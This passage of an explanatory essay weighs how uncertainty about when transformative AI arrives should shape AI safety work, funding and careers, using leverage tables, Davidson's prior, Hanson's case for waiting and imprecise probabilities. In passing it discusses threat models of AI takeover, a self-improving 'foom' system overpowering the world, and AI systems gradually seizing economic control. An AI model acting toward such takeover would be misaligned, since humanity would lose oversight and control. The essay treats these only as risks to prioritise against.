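Taylor's estimates of the risk of extreme power concentration show why the middle date, 2035, is best. For 2027, she gives China a 10% chance of gaining a decisive advantage over every other country, and a 50% chance of extreme concentration if it does. She gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining such an advantage, and a 22% chance of a coup if it does. The combined risk is 24%. By 2035, the American coup risk falls to 10% because progress is slower and the world is better prepared, and the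 combined risk falls to about 20%. By 2045, the combined risk rises again because China's chance of a decisive advantage has reached 50%.

These are guesses, and the authors call some of their numbers illegible. They initially expected later dates to look better, and they say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put 2027 first. Taylor's estimates for 2027 and 2035 would tie if she lowered one number, the 55% in the fourth row, to 42%. The note still establishes that anyone comparing dates needs to consider the value of success as well as its likelihood.

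On their numbers, lowering the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario does as much good as lowering it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. This comparison leaves out how likely each scenario is. Someone who could lower the risk by one point in the 2035 scenario, and thought that scenario twice as likely, would need to lower it by about three points in the 2027 scenario to justify focusing on 2027.

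MacAskill and Taylor think that researchers and policy experts who already know the field well can probably meet the lower of these bars, and should aim at the earlier end of the next two to ten years. They advise funders to aim closer to 2035, because tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well in a year or two, and a slower transition might let funders pay for large numbers of AI systems that can do research about as well as humans and are still under control.

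Funders can also grow their resources while they wait. The note mentions annual growth of 10–25% for the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and funds much of AI safety. At those rates, its resources would grow by a factor of 2.4 to 7.5 by 2035. But under logarithmic returns, a donor whose money grows only as fast as everyone else's work keeps the same share of the total and gains nothing by waiting. Waiting helps her only if her money grows faster than the field or if she can later fund something that isn't available now.

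The advice is different again for people trying to improve the future in ways other than preventing takeover, for instance by making coups harder or public debate better informed:

good done by improving the future = improvement × probability of avoiding takeover

Their work is wasted if AI takes over. MacAskill and Taylor expect a takeover to be less likely if automation comes later, because more people will have worked on safety and progress will be slower, so they tentatively suggest aiming at dates such as 2045. They are unsure whether the work would bring a larger or smaller improvement by then. People will understand the problems better, but those who now have friends and colleagues at the leading companies may have little influence if a government, particularly China's, is building the AI.

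Their expectation about takeover might also be wrong. Today's systems learn from human writing, which may make it unusually easy to teach them human values. An AI that arrives in 2045 is less likely to learn this way.

### Whether enough people are preparing for early arrival

Greenblatt agrees with Ord that beliefs about when transformative AI will arrive should cover a wide range of dates, but he thinks most people in the field should still focus on early arrival. He gives a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated within two and a half years, and a 50% chance within five.

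He also thinks leverage is higher if AI arrives early, because fewer people will have worked on the problem, less will have changed, and the danger will be greater. He adds that people think more concretely, and probably make fewer mistakes, about events a few years away. Finally, he expects work aimed at early arrival to remain fairly useful if AI arrives late, and thinks work aimed at late arrival carries over less well. In the illustration with 50 units, this last point was enough to assign every unit to work aimed at early arrival.

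Much of his disagreement with Ord is about probability. For someone who gives even odds to the next five years, early arrival deserves most of the attention as soon as leverage is slightly higher there. With Ord's one in five, leverage would have to be four times as high before those five years mattered as much as all later dates together. (They are forecasting different milestones, and Greenblatt's would probably come first, so the gap between their beliefs is smaller than it looks.)

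Ord accepts much of the argument about leverage. In an interview with Rob Wiblin published as *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he agrees that work on early arrival is more concrete and more neglected, and that it concerns the period when society is least prepared. He recommends that governments, universities and charities hedge against early arrival by giving it somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify. But he suspects that people who already work on AI safety have gone beyond hedging and are betting on early arrival.

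Ord's case for slower projects relies on how much they can grow. In 2009 he and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to donate part of their income. It now has more than 10,000 members, and Ord estimates that it has done thousands of times as much good as his own donations could have done. About ten years ago he met Allan Dafoe, who was trying to start a field called AI governance, and Ord didn't know what the term meant. Hundreds of people now work in the field.

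These two projects were great successes, and most attempts to found a movement or a field achieve much less. But a project with a 5% chance of doing 100 times as much good as the alternative, and a 95% chance of doing none, is still worth five times as much in expectation. If there is a 50% chance that AI arrives first, it is worth 2.5 times as much.

The researcher Michael Dickens doubts that the safety community is hedging well. In the reports he has seen on problems other than alignment, writers almost never discuss how to solve those problems if AI comes soon. They propose more research, which takes time. He also thinks too many people work on alignment and too few on delaying AI, since the sooner AI arrives, the less likely alignment research is to finish in time.

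Ord admits that it is hard to know what everyone is working on, and the best allocation depends heavily on this. In the illustration, a community with 50 units should give 30 of them to early arrival if other people are doing 10 units of relevant work, and none if they are doing 50. Dickens argues that counting people isn't enough to measure that work. A thousand people who say they expect AI soon add very little to the total for early arrival if their projects need ten years.

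Some preparations for early arrival would do harm if AI came late. One critic of a strategy for short timelines worried about gambles that make sense only to someone who is sure that AI is near, because they damage trust or use up money that people would need later. Another reader pointed out that AI companies use a similar argument to justify building more powerful systems, saying that AI is coming soon, so careful people should lead its development. That reasoning may make AI arrive sooner, which would hurt everyone.

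The calculation should include any harm an action would do if AI arrives later than expected. Suppose a dramatic public campaign would do 10 units of good if AI arrives within five years, and 3 units of harm otherwise, because people would stop listening once the predicted date had passed. Its expected value is +3.5 units using Greenblatt's 50% probability of arrival within five years, and −0.4 units using Ord's 20%.

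### One career and a whole field

In the interview, Ord said the field should cover every plausible period while individuals specialise. Someone who can achieve something now should carry on, he said, and someone with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years shouldn't abandon it because AI might come first. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gave similar advice to the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi in May 2026. He described futures ranging from artificial general intelligence by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades. A senior official can do a lot if it arrives by 2029, but a new graduate can do very little, so the two needn't plan for the same future.

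The arithmetic supports them. The community in the illustration divides its effort because returns diminish, but one person's work is usually too small for its returns to diminish much. If she splits her career between work suited to early arrival and work suited to late arrival, she mostly just loses the benefit of specializing.

Before anyone in that community has started, a unit of work aimed at early arrival does 3.3 times as much good as one aimed at middle arrival. Even then, someone who is four times as good at work aimed at middle arrival should choose it. Once the community has reached the best split, the two kinds of work are equally valuable, so each person should do whichever she is better at.

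This works only if people know roughly what others are doing. If everyone looks at the same initial figures and chooses to focus on early arrival, a community with 50 units loses 7% of the possible benefit and a community with 500 loses 46%. Large funders are in the best position to notice and correct this, because they see many people's plans at once and can pay for the work that is missing.

Fear of looking foolish could also distort the balance between preparing for early and late arrival. Cotton-Barratt worried in 2015 that few people would spend twenty years preparing for an early arrival that probably wouldn't happen, because their work would later look like an obvious waste. Ord now describes the opposite fear, of spending years on a slow project and feeling like a chump when AI makes it obsolete. Either choice may still have been right, and a field that prepares for AI arriving in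 any period should expect many of its members to be disappointed.

### Planning for the futures in which the work can succeed

Some people plan for the futures that end well rather than the most likely ones. One contributor to an online forum gave AI a 70% chance of arriving within 20 years, but planned as though it were about 30 years away. The contributor reasoned that in more than 80% of the futures where people build safe AI, they first gain at least five years, either by agreeing to wait or by using a limited AI system to help negotiate a delay.

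This is correct if early arrival is hopeless. Suppose AI has a 90% chance of arriving early, and nothing anyone does will help if it does. The woman's work can then make a difference only if AI arrives late, so she should plan entirely for that, even though she should expect to fail.

This reasoning goes wrong when early arrival is dangerous but not hopeless. Suppose early and late arrival are equally likely, and that things go well 10% of the time if AI is early and 50% of the time if it is late. AI then arrives late in five out of six good futures. But if her work would raise the 10% to 12% and the 50% to only 51%, two-thirds of the good she does comes from early arrival. She should weight each future by how much her work would improve its chances, which may be not at all even if that future is very likely to go well.

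The forum contributor saw another limit to the reasoning. If most good futures are ones in which people gained extra time, someone has to do the work of gaining it, and that work is urgent even for a person whose other plans assume transformative AI is thirty years away.

People can also be tempted to keep assuming good luck until a favourite project would work. A plan might need governments to agree on a delay, the leading company to cooperate and a new technique to succeed, each with a one in three chance. If these are independent, the plan has a 1 in 27 chance of working, so to be as worthwhile as a plan that needs no luck, it must do at least 27 times as much good when it works.

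## What present safety work is worth if AI is probably more than 150 years away

Suppose someone's median estimate is that transformative AI will arrive in 180 years, and they conclude that AI safety can be left to people who haven't been born yet.

Someone who says AI is probably more than 150 years away puts more than half of their probability beyond year 150, but hasn't said where they put the rest. If they put 51% beyond year 150, the other 49% could be on the next 20 years or on the 20 years just before year 150. Present safety work would be worth a lot in the first case and very little in the second, so judging its worth requires knowing their near-term probability.

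### Three beliefs with a median of 180 years

He might have little idea how hard AI is to build, which gives his belief a heavy tail. The gamma distribution with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 60 has a median of 180 years. He might instead be sure that AI has the same 0.385% chance of arriving every year. Or he might be fairly confident about the date itself, with an 80% interval from year 123 to year 264. (In this last case, the logarithm of the arrival time follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3.)

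We assume that a unit of safety work done now does 1 unit of good if AI arrives within 20 years, 0.3 if it arrives in years 21 to 50, 0.1 in years 51 to 150, and 0.02 after that. These values are invented. They fall steeply because the field will probably grow and because it is hard to tell now which work will be useful much later. The last row of the table is for someone who expects AI much sooner.

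| Belief | Years 1–20 | Years 21–50 | Years 51–150 | Later | Value of present work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Leverage* | *1* | *0.3* | *0.1* | *0.02* | – |
| Heavy tail, median 180 years | 13% | 13% | 20% | 53% | 0.20 |
| Constant hazard rate, median 180 years | 7% | 10% | 26% | 56% | 0.14 |
| Tightly clustered, median 180 years | About 0% | About 0% | 27% | 73% | 0.04 |
| Constant hazard rate, median 12 years | 69% | 26% | 6% | About 0% | 0.77 |

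For the heavy-tailed belief, the sum is:

0.134 × 1 + 0.127 × 0.3 + 0.204 × 0.1 + 0.535 × 0.02 = 0.20

Present safety work is worth about five times as much under the heavy-tailed belief as under the clustered one, even though both have the same median. A fifteenfold increase in the median, from 12 years to 180, divides the value of the work by 3.8 if the belief is heavy-tailed and by 18 if it is clustered.

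About two-thirds of the value under the heavy-tailed belief comes from the 13% chance of arrival within 20 years. So if the friend holds that belief and still decides to work on AI safety, he should mostly do the same work as people who expect AI soon.

Leverage is hardest to estimate for distant dates. In the next table, it stays at 1 for the first 20 years and 0.3 for the following 30, and only the later values vary.

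| Belief | No value after year 50 | 0.1, then 0.02 after year 150 | 0.2 at every date after year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy tail, median 180 years | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Constant hazard rate, median 180 years | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Tightly clustered, median 180 years | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Constant hazard rate, median 12 years | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

How much present safety work can help if AI arrives late is decisive for someone with the clustered belief, but makes almost no difference to someone who expects AI soon. If the friend is sure that AI is far off, he should spend his time thinking about what kind of work would last.

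### How anyone could be sure of a date two centuries away

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has a view close to the clustered belief. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, he put human-level AI at least a century away and perhaps several centuries. He thinks the near-term probability depends on how "lumpy" progress is. If a single breakthrough could produce human-level AI, an average wait of two centuries would mean a 1-in-200 chance every year, which he grants might be high enough to act on. If progress instead comes in many small steps, he expects AI to take roughly two centuries, "10% less or 10% more".

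Over 20 years, a 1-in-200 annual chance adds up to 9.5%. If progress takes many small steps instead, the chance over the same period is practically zero. Hanson thinks small steps are more likely because most innovation has happened that way. A few papers in any academic field get far more citations than the rest, but they account for a fairly small share of all citations. The speed and efficiency of each year's best locomotive have also improved fairly smoothly since about 1800. He accepted that AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, was a large single advance, but thought it no bigger than others in seventy years of computing.

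Even if progress is smooth, a forecaster can't predict when AI will arrive without knowing how much progress remains. Hanson said in the interview that someone with no idea how close AI is should still treat its arrival as fairly random. But he thought people could roughly tell that it was not close, because nearly all researchers with long and broad experience of AI said so.

They no longer do, judging by the recent Cybernews and AI Impacts surveys. Hanson may have been right that progress is smooth, but smooth progress can also be fast.

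The record of long-range forecasting doesn't support a narrow interval around a distant date either. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Luke Muehlhauser (2019) looked for evidence on the accuracy of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found he could learn very little. Many old forecasts were too vague to check. One from 1964 predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 without saying what would count as one. Forecasters rarely stated how confident they were, and nobody had recorded what a simple extrapolation would have predicted, so even a correct forecast might have been an easy one.

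The best evidence Muehlhauser found came from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who asked experts to forecast politics and economics up to 25 years ahead. When Tetlock published his results in 2005, few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due. Accuracy fell towards chance at around five years, though by less than Muehlhauser had expected from how people cite the study.

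This is a reason not to be very confident in forecasts 180 years ahead, though it doesn't show that AI will come soon. If the friend gives equal weight to the clustered and heavy-tailed beliefs, his probability of near-term AI is about 7%, and present safety work is worth 0.12, three times its value under the clustered belief alone.

### Davidson's 2021 prior

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a forecast written for the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy, shows how someone can expect a very long wait for AGI without ruling out a short one. Davidson defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956, when AI became a research field, and who hears each year how much research and computing power has gone into AI and that nobody has built AGI yet. He then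 asked what this person should believe in 2021 about when AGI will arrive.

After 64 years without AGI, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20% chance by 2036. But the rule would have given the researchers of 1956 a 50% chance of succeeding in their first year, and Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) notes that it would have given them a 91% chance within ten years.

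Davidson therefore replaced the 50% with a more sensible chance for the first year. He looked at how long it had taken to develop other ambitious technologies that scientists were deliberately trying to build, technologies that had transformed work, and proofs of notable mathematical conjectures. He settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central figure. In his preferred version, the chance for the next year after *n* failures is then 1 in 300 + *n*, so from 2021:

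P(no AGI within t years) = 364 / (364 + t)

This has the same form as the heavy-tailed belief with *a* = 1. It gives transformative AI a 4% chance of arriving by 2036 and a 5% chance within 20 years, but the median arrival is 364 years away and 71% of the probability lies beyond year 150. With the leverages above, present safety work would be worth 0.10.

Calendar years may be the wrong unit, since far more people work on AI now than in 1956. Davidson also counted each 1% increase in the total research done so far, or in the computing power used for the largest AI system. Both were growing quickly, so many more attempts would fit into the years before 2036, and the central estimates rose to 8% and 15% respectively. He gave each of the three methods a starting weight of 30% and kept 10% for the possibility that AGI can't be built. This gave overall estimates of about 8% by 2036 and 20% by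 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave 1% to 18% by 2036 and 5% to 35% by 2100.

Interpolating between the central figures gives about a 9% chance of AGI within 20 years of 2021 and a 15% chance within 50. Safety work done in 2021 would have been worth between 0.12 and 0.19 times its value if AGI were certain to arrive early, depending on how the remaining 85% was spread. Someone at that time could have put the chance of AGI this century at one in five and still found safety work worth more than a tenth of that value.

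Davidson also calculated that 64 years of failure only reduced the yearly chance of AGI from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. He concluded that the failures so far can't justify giving AGI much less than a 5% chance by 2036. Anyone who gave it so low a chance must have thought, even before research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

Davidson's figures are now out of date. He meant them as a prior, to be updated after looking at how close AI systems are to AGI. In 2021 he thought this update would lower the near-term figures, because the systems of the time were nowhere near AGI. Later evidence has raised them instead. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post about software engineering, raises an earlier estimate of the chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from around 15% to just under 30%. Davidson's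 prior gave AGI about a 6% chance of arriving by 2030. The two milestones differ, but not by enough to explain the gap.

Suppose the friend formed his belief around 2021, and that what people have seen since is three times as likely if AI arrives within 20 years of now as if it arrives later. His updated beliefs would be:

| Belief before the evidence | Within 20 years, before and after | Beyond 150 years, before and after |
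|---|---|---|
| Heavy tail | 13% → 32% | 53% → 42% |
| Constant hazard rate | 7% → 19% | 56% → 49% |
| Tightly clustered | About 0% → about 0% | 73% → 73% |

With either the heavy-tailed or the constant-hazard belief, he could no longer think that AI is probably more than 150 years away. If the evidence were ten times as likely under early arrival, his near-term probability would be 61% with the heavy tail and 44% with the constant hazard rate. The clustered belief would barely change in either case because it starts with a near-term probability of less than one in a trillion, which he would need extraordinary grounds to justify.

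He could reply that recent progress is weak evidence. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* finds this year's evidence less decisive than it looks, with models still struggling at complex real-world tasks. That is a fair reason to update by less. But to keep his 180-year median, he has to think the past five years are almost no evidence about when AI will arrive, and he should be able to say what he would have expected to see if it were close.

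### Hanson's case for waiting

Hanson has a separate argument for leaving safety work until later. People will know much more about AI when they have examples to study, and useful preparation usually deals with concrete designs. Resources saved today will also have grown by then. He thinks these two advantages should normally justify waiting, unless early work has unusual leverage for some special reason.

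He asks people to imagine giving someone in the year 1000 the job of dealing with nuclear war, social media addiction or police invasions of privacy. Nobody then could have helped, even by founding a field to study the problem. He thinks a field is worth building only when the time left roughly matches the time it takes to build one.

The analogy fits the clustered belief. It fits the heavy-tailed belief less well, because that belief gives AI a 13% chance of arriving within 20 years, and nobody in the year 1000 should have given nuclear weapons a chance that high. If a useful field takes 20 years to build, the heavy-tailed belief implies a 13% chance that the friend will be too late even if he starts today.

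Hanson recognises one good reason to act early, the possibility of what he calls "foom", in which a single AI system improves itself so quickly that it overpowers the rest of the world before anyone can react. People who expect foom but don't know when it will happen have to do their safety work beforehand. Hanson considers foom possible but thinks others overestimate its probability.

*Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, a post by Wei Dai, gives reasons for urgency that don't depend on foom. Many AI systems could gradually take control of the economy over years, which might still be too quick for anyone to solve alignment from scratch. Safe systems may also be slower and more expensive to build, so if unsafe ones come first, the safe ones might never catch up. Hanson replied in the comments that solving a problem depends mostly on the total resources people devote to it, and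 much less on how long they spend, so if there will be some warning, people can save now and make a large push later.

Several commenters doubted that a push can replace time. Fifty average physicists would not have invented general relativity in Einstein's place, and fifty Einsteins would not have done it fifty times as fast. Another suggested that the output of a software project grows with the time spent multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers. On that rule, ten people working for a century produce as much as ten billion people working for a decade. (The same commenter pointed out that the rule is too gloomy when the problem needs one breakthrough that a small team could make, since a hundred independent teams have many more chances than one.)

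For someone with a 180-year median, the most relevant reply came from a participant who argued that the safest approaches to alignment seem to depend on solving hard philosophical problems. That may well take a century even if people start now, so starting only after a clear ten-year warning would be hopeless. Hanson doubted that solving them would help much, and expected more from work on actual systems once they exist.

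Suppose the reply is right, the work takes exactly 100 years, and nobody can speed it up. The friend's community can start now or in 50 years.

| Belief | Chance of finishing too late if they start now | Chance of finishing too late if they start in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy tail | 39% | 47% |
| Constant hazard rate | 32% | 44% |
| Tightly clustered | 3% | 27% |

Starting now helps most under the clustered belief, the same belief that made ordinary safety work nearly worthless. Under the other two, much of the danger is that AI arrives within a century, too soon even for work that starts now. So the friend can't use his confidence in a late date to dismiss all present work. But this assumes the work takes about a century, which is a guess. If it took 30 years, someone with the clustered belief could safely wait 50 years before starting, because the chance of AI arriving within 80 years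 would be well under 1%.

Another participant questioned whether resources for safety work can be saved for later. A researcher who stops working on alignment doesn't create two researchers in the future. A donor who saves money may find that, once the warning signs are clear, money is plentiful but people who can use it well are still scarce. Hanson answered that people must be able to move something from the present to the future, or there would be nothing to discuss. He has a point about money, but some talent is wasted if nobody uses it now.

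He also worries that early warnings will backfire. If the public hears about the danger for decades and nothing happens, people may dismiss it when it is real. This risk comes mainly from loud public campaigns and is greatest if AI really is 150 years away. Quiet mathematical work on decision theory adds little to it.

Hanson's argument is about how many people should work on AI safety now. He thinks a few people should follow any problem that society will eventually have to solve, so that they can tell everyone else when it is getting close. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), he restated his case but admitted that he had read only a small fraction of the newer writing and might be missing something.

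### Other dangers that could come first

The friend may have better things to do even if safety work has some value. In *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety*, a January 2020 talk, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris listed the assumptions behind his choice of career. He thought it obvious that nobody should work on AI safety if AI were 500 years away and whole-brain emulation were 20 years away. Whole-brain emulation means scanning a human brain and running it on a computer. The same would apply if any other threat to humanity's survival were likely to arrive well before AI.

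Shlegeris wanted to work on the "next big deal", meaning an event so disruptive that it makes no sense to plan specific steps for after it. Nuclear war and powerful genetic engineering of humans were other candidates besides AI. He has said that he would probably not work on AI safety if he thought the chance of AGI within 50 years was below 30%. One reader was surprised, and doubted that biotechnology or nanotechnology would change the world very quickly without help from AI.

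By this standard the friend should do something else. He gives transformative AI a 26% chance of arriving within 50 years if his belief has a heavy tail, 18% if it has a constant hazard rate, and almost zero if it is clustered.

The threshold is a reasonable summary of one person's alternatives, but it doesn't work well as a general rule because it doesn't depend on when within the 50 years AI might come. Someone who puts 30% on years 21 to 50 and no probability on earlier years would meet the threshold. With the leverages above, safety work would be worth at most 0.16 to that person, less than the 0.20 it is worth under the heavy-tailed belief that doesn't meet it.

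Dangers that could come before AI also reduce the value of work aimed at distant dates. Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance of another event making present AI safety work irrelevant. Under the constant hazard rate, AI would then have only a 28% chance of coming first, and the value of present work would fall from 0.14 to 0.10. The loss is less than a third because half of the original value came from the next 20 years, when the other event is still unlikely. Work that is useful only in year 180 would lose 84% of its value.

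*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) explains that a later arrival of AI gives people more time to solve alignment, but also leaves humanity facing other threats for longer without superintelligent AI, which could reduce most of them. The paper identifies synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology as particular concerns. At a risk of 0.2% a year, the chance of such a catastrophe would reach 26% over 150 years. Someone who expects AI very late therefore has a good reason to work on preventing engineered pandemics.

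A common reply is that when the stakes are so high, even a modest near-term probability is enough to justify safety work now. The constant hazard rate gives a 7% chance that AI arrives within 20 years. If AI would cause a disaster on the scale of extinction in one case out of ten, the chance of such a disaster within 20 years is about 0.7%. People insure against much less likely events with much smaller losses.

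That is a strong reply to someone who wants to ignore AI altogether, but it doesn't help the friend choose between AI and another danger that could kill everyone. If an engineered pandemic had a 0.7% chance of killing everyone in the same period, the stakes would be equal, and he should work on whichever risk he can reduce more.

### What could last 150 years

The leverage of 0.02 for distant arrival was meant for ordinary safety research. The friend might do better with work that keeps its value, such as developing theory, founding an institution or investing money.

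History has few good examples of people preparing for a distant technology. One of the most promising is Leó Szilárd, a physicist who foresaw the atomic bomb. *New report* (2015), from the AI alignment research institute MIRI, summarises a case study of him by Katja Grace, who later led the surveys of AI researchers. Szilárd correctly predicted that a nuclear chain reaction was possible and could power a bomb thousands of times stronger than any before it. He patented the idea secretly in 1934, eleven years before the first bomb. The patent neither kept the technology secret nor interested the military, if those were his aims.

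Szilárd persuaded other physicists to withhold sensitive results for a time, until the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie published a paper that led several powers to start weapons programmes. He and Einstein alerted President Roosevelt in 1939, but the committee Roosevelt set up doesn't seem to have caused the later acceleration of the American programme. According to MIRI, Grace concludes that Szilárd probably slowed the German project a little in expectation, though that project was far behind for other reasons.

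So an expert who was right about the technology and only eleven years early had a small and uncertain effect. This is one case, and nobody has separately checked the summary's conclusions. Still, the friend would have to act 150 years early, without knowing what the technology will look like.

Theory is more likely than most work to last that long, because a correct proof stays correct. Theory might also be useful if AI arrives early. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that research humans could not finish for decades is still worth starting, since AI systems may be able to continue it. The more clearly people have worked out a line of research, the better they can direct an AI to develop it, rather than relying on the AI's judgment about what to study.

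Commenters objected that AI companies may not spend computing power on a theory they don't respect, that the systems doing the research might not be trustworthy, and that a mistaken theory could mislead them. One reader guessed that short timelines cut the usefulness of such research by a factor of ten, and suspected that theorists liked the argument because it justified what they were already doing.

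Suppose we take the factor of ten seriously and give a unit of theory a leverage of 0.1 if AI arrives within 20 years, 0.3 if it arrives in years 21 to 150, and 0.2 if it arrives later. That unit would be worth about 0.22 under the heavy-tailed belief and 0.23 under the other two, while ordinary safety work was worth 0.20, 0.14 and 0.04 under the three beliefs. On these invented numbers, theory is slightly better than ordinary work under the heavy-tailed belief and more than five times better under the most tightly clustered one. For someone with a 12-year median, theory is worth only 0.16, compared with 0.77 for ordinary work.

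The 0.2 may be too high, because people will rediscover much of today's theory within 150 years if it turns out to matter. A result that saves later researchers two years of work is worth only those two years. The friend should choose problems that probably won't attract anyone else soon, or problems that later work has to build on.

An institution could pass on people and knowledge as well as papers, but only if it survives with its purpose intact. If it has a 0.5% chance each year of closing or drifting to another purpose, it has a 47% chance of lasting 150 years. At 2% a year, the chance is 5%. A few universities have lasted eight centuries, though people tend to remember them and forget the institutions that failed. Even those universities now teach subjects that their founders would not have recognised, which suggests that an institution able to adapt for that long may not keep doing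 one particular thing.

Money is more flexible, since future trustees can spend it on whatever turns out to help. As before, only growth relative to other people's work on AI safety adds leverage. If a fund earns 3% a year after inflation and that work grows by 2% a year, the fund's leverage grows by about 1% a year. The trustees may also lose the money or stop caring about AI safety.

| Annual chance of losing the money or its purpose | Chance of surviving 150 years | Expected growth of the fund | Growth relative to other people's work |
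|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 84 times | 4.3 times |
| 1% | 22% | 19 times | 0.96 times |
| 2% | 5% | 4.1 times | 0.21 times |

Even if a fund would otherwise grow 84-fold, a 1% annual risk of loss cancels its expected gain relative to the field. At 2%, it can also expect to lose nearly four-fifths of its original value on the same measure. Even a fund that stays perfectly faithful to its purpose can't have a risk of zero, because a catastrophe that ends civilisation counts as a loss.

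Saving can still beat doing research now if AI is that far off. A fund that keeps 0.21 of its value is about ten times as useful as research with a leverage of 0.02, assuming that money will buy useful work when the time comes. Hanson's advice to save therefore suits someone with the clustered belief. But if the friend's belief has a heavy tail, saving would give up much of the good that present work could do if AI came within 20 years, because money arriving in the last few years can't buy ten years of experience. He can reduce this loss by telling the trustees to spend as soon as they see signs that AI is near, but if AI arrived suddenly, the money would go unspent.

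### How much better safety work has to be

Whether the friend should work on AI safety depends on what else he would do. To compare the options, he first estimates how much good a year of his safety work would do if AI were certain to arrive within 20 years. He then divides that by the good a year on his next-best cause would do if AI never interfered. If the ratio is ten, a belief that reduces the value of safety work to 0.20 of that estimate still leaves it twice as good as the alternative.

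The value of safety work depends partly on what else the money could fund. Money spent on malaria nets saves lives within a few years, whatever happens with AI. A project that takes 40 years to produce benefits may be worthless if AI arrives first, so believing that AI will arrive late makes that project more attractive and safety work less so. The table shows how many times better safety work has to be, before any discount for late arrival, to match each kind of alternative.

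| Belief | Alternative that pays off at once | Alternative that pays off in 40 years, if AI hasn't arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Tightly clustered, median 180 years | 24 | 24 |
| Constant hazard rate, median 180 years | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Heavy tail, median 180 years | 4.9 | 3.8 |
| The woman's distribution, median 30 years | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Constant hazard rate, median 12 years | 1.3 | 0.13 |

An experienced alignment researcher with no other specialist skills might put the ratio at 10. She should continue her research if she holds either of the more open-minded beliefs, and stop only if she is confident that AI will not arrive for at least a century. A doctor with good ideas about preventing pandemics might put the ratio at 2. He should stay in medicine under all three beliefs with a 180-year median, though he might reconsider if he adopted the belief with a 12-year median.

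The friend may find the ratio as hard to estimate as the arrival date. He may not be able to tell whether his own is 3 or 30, a range that includes every threshold in the table for a 180-year median. If so, he would probably learn more from trying both kinds of work for a few months than from another argument about which century AI will arrive in.

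## When no single distribution can be defended

The friend with a 180-year median might not be able to choose between the heavy-tailed belief, the constant hazard rate and the tightly clustered belief. He could average them into a single distribution, but only if he could say how much weight each deserves. If he can't defend any particular weights, his belief is the set of all three distributions.

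He may still be able to decide without settling on one belief. For safety work to beat a cause whose benefits come immediately, the ratio he needs ranges from 4.9 under the heavy-tailed belief to 24 under the clustered one. If his own ratio is 30, he should work on safety whichever belief he adopts, and if it is 3, he should do something else. His choice depends on the belief only if his ratio is between 4.9 and 24.

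### A fair coin and a bent one

Suppose a ticket pays $100 if a coin lands heads. If the buyer knows the coin is fair, the chance of heads is 50% and the ticket is worth $50. Now suppose someone has bent the coin and nobody has tossed it since. The buyer might treat every possible bias as equally likely. This single distribution is very wide, but it still gives heads a 50% chance and the ticket a value of $50.

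Or she might say she has no grounds for weighting the possible biases equally, or in any other way. Her belief about heads is then a set containing every probability from 0% to 100%, and the ticket could be worth anything from $0 to $100. She can't average these values because she has no weights for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a set to a committee in which each member holds one exact distribution that fits the evidence.

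The same difficulty can arise with arrival dates. Suppose a forecaster knows only that AI has the same chance of arriving every year, and that the average wait is between 10 and 100 years. If she treats all those waits as equally likely, she gets a 37% chance of arrival within 20 years. But she could describe the same knowledge as a hazard rate of between 1% and 10% a year. If she treats all those rates as equally likely, she gets 62%. Both methods are meant to be neutral, and her evidence doesn't favour either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits an argument of this kind to the philosopher Jake Chandler.

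In the earlier example, preparing for AI was worthwhile if the near-term probability was above 20%. Both 37% and 62% are above that threshold, so this forecaster should prepare even though she can't choose between them.

### When the threshold lies inside the set

Suppose preparing is worth 100 if AI arrives within 20 years and nothing otherwise, while some other work is worth 5 for certain. Preparing is better if the probability of AI arriving within 20 years is above 5%.

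If the woman's set runs from 1% to 30%, the expected value of preparing runs from 1 to 30, and she can't rank the two options from her beliefs. If the set runs from 8% to 30%, preparing is worth at least 8 on every distribution in it, so she should prepare. Even a set as narrow as 4% to 6% would leave her unable to rank the options, whereas she should still prepare if the set ran from 8% to 90%.

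Being stuck is different from facing a tie, because slightly improving one option may not settle the choice. At exactly 5%, the options are equally good, so raising the value of the other work from 5 to 6 makes it the better choice. With the set that runs from 1% to 30%, preparing is still better on some distributions and worse on others after the same increase.

Evidence can move the whole set past the threshold. If she learns something that is three times as likely if AI is less than 20 years away than if it isn't, her set moves from 1–30% to about 3–56%, which still contains the 5% threshold. Evidence that is six times as likely would move it to about 6–72%, which is entirely above the threshold, so she should prepare.

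But someone who starts with every probability from 0% to 100% will still have all of them after any such evidence. Philosophers call this belief inertia, and Susanna Rinard concludes from it that nobody should start from such a state. A person who really believed that the chance of AI within 20 years could be anything at all could never learn otherwise, even though that belief may sound modest.

### Three rules for choosing from a set

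A third option helps show how the main decision rules differ. Suppose the woman could also hedge, which is worth 3 for certain plus another 30 if AI arrives within 20 years. Her set of probabilities for AI arriving by then runs from 1% to 30%.

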